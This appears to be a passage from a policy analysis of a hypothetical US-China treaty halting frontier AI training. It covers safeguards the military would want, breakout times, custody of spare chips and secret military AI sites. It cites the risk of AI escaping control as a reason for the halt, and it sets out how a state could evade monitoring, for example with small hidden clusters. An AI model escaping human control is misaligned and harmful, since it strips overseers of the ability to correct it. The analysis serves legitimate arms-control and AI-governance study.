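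Obama promised an average of $8.5 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of the Pentagon's 2026 budget of $1 trillion, so a similar sum would be affordable for a halt. But the hawks of 2010 wanted a more reliable nuclear arsenal, and money could buy something close to that because the treaty permitted it. The NSA wants a successor to Mythos, which a halt would forbid regardless of spending. More analysts and better-defended networks would reduce the harm from not having one, and the halt would also make it unlawful for China to build its own.

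The agencies would want the promises written into the resolution of ratification. According to the Congressional Research Service, Biden told the Senate in 1999 that conditions in such a resolution could bind later presidents, while Clinton's safeguards could not because they were only statements of policy. Senators could use a condition to set a minimum yearly budget for AI monitoring, though a later Congress would still have to vote for the money.

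Finke warns that developers who expect a fixed-term agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to resume development. He would have a new organisation propose conditions for relaxing the limits that address the risks of AI escaping control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The chiefs could support this arrangement more easily than a commitment lasting decades, but someone who thinks alignment research needs decades would see it as only a pause in the race.

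### Readiness to resume training

Military officials would want to be ready to resume training if the treaty collapsed, just as the Joint Chiefs in 1963 wanted to be ready to resume atmospheric tests. China could end a halt by expelling inspectors and starting a training run the same day.

Preparations on either side shorten the breakout time, the time a country would need to finish training a dangerous model after deciding to leave the treaty. The figures below use the previous section's assumptions, under which 100,000 chips need just under five months for the training run. The time to rebuild a disabled cluster is based on Finke's two construction times, and the figures assume that work starts only after any notice period has expired.

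| Clusters during the halt | Time to a dangerous model after four months' notice | Time if the country gives no notice |
|---|---|---|
| Intact and running existing models | 9 months | 5 months |
| Disabled, with four months to rebuild | 13 months | 9 months |
| Disabled, with twelve months to rebuild | 21 months | 17 months |

Only the condition of the clusters can slow a government that ignores the notice period. If agencies on both sides keep using existing models, most clusters will stay intact, and the shortest times will apply. More chips would shorten those times further, since a million could finish the run in about two weeks.

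An American general would like the top row for the United States and the bottom row for China, but a treaty with equal terms can't give him that. He could still argue that readiness on both sides makes the halt more stable. If China broke out of the treaty, the United States could restart within days and would still have its lead, so China would gain little. In 1963, the Joint Chiefs reasoned similarly about atmospheric nuclear tests.

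The argument for readiness is weaker if the main danger is that neither country can control the AI it builds. If clusters were kept ready, a mistaken report of Chinese cheating could lead both countries to train at full speed within a week, in a crisis and with no agreed safety rules. Keeping clusters disabled would give diplomats several more months to find out whether the report was true. The treaty would need votes both from senators worried mostly about China, who should prefer readiness, and from senators worried mostly about losing control of AI, who should prefer delay.

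Custody of spare chips could give each of them something. The two countries would keep using the chips they needed for existing models, while inspectors sealed the rest in guarded stores. The sites in use could also have the slow connections between small groups of chips described in the previous section. An operator would then have to rewire a site before a large run, which inspectors might notice.

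Finke mentions proposals for stronger custody, in which the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them could stop development by withholding its key. The chiefs would almost certainly refuse to let China switch off computers that American forces were using in a war, but they might let it hold a key to a warehouse of unused chips, particularly if they got a key to a warehouse in China.

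### Secret military sites

If the treaty allowed narrow military AI, the Pentagon and the Chinese army would both want to keep theirs secret. Neither would want the other country's inspectors to read the code that guides its drones, so each would ask for sites that inspectors could not enter.

Even a small site could break the rules unseen. With 1,000 chips, a military laboratory could exceed the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. The much larger run that the previous section treated as dangerous would take it 40 years with today's methods. If secret research made training three times as efficient every year, that run would take only about two months by the end of a five-year agreement, so a limit of 1,000 chips might not stay safe. The ban on research should slow such progress, but inspectors would find it hardest to enforce at these sites.

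Secret sites would also make other evidence harder to interpret. Under a treaty without exemptions, a guarded data centre on a Chinese base is suspicious, and so is a group of leading researchers who stop publishing and move there. If the treaty allows secret military AI, Beijing can say that the people there are working on drones. A technician inside may not know whether the work is illegal, which makes him less likely to report it. The agencies would therefore have less to tell the Senate, even if their satellites and informants were working perfectly.

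Negotiators could reduce the damage by letting military sites keep their software secret but not their hardware. Inspectors could count the chips at a site and check the cables between them without reading any code. The treaty could limit the number of chips at such sites and lower the limit each year to allow for better methods. The Pentagon would dislike a falling limit, and it would have to admit foreign inspectors to buildings it now keeps closed. In return, it would get the same access to Chinese bases, which the intelligence agencies would value.

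Senators would have their own reasons to resist a very generous package. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2009 that opponents of the test ban might demand so many safeguards that supporters no longer thought the treaty worthwhile. The Kreps model also gives undecided senators a reason to be wary. Chiefs who received secret sites, full readiness and a larger budget would give up so little that they might endorse a halt even if they expected China to break it. An undecided senator would have better grounds to believe them if they endorsed it in return for better monitoring and a shorter notice period.
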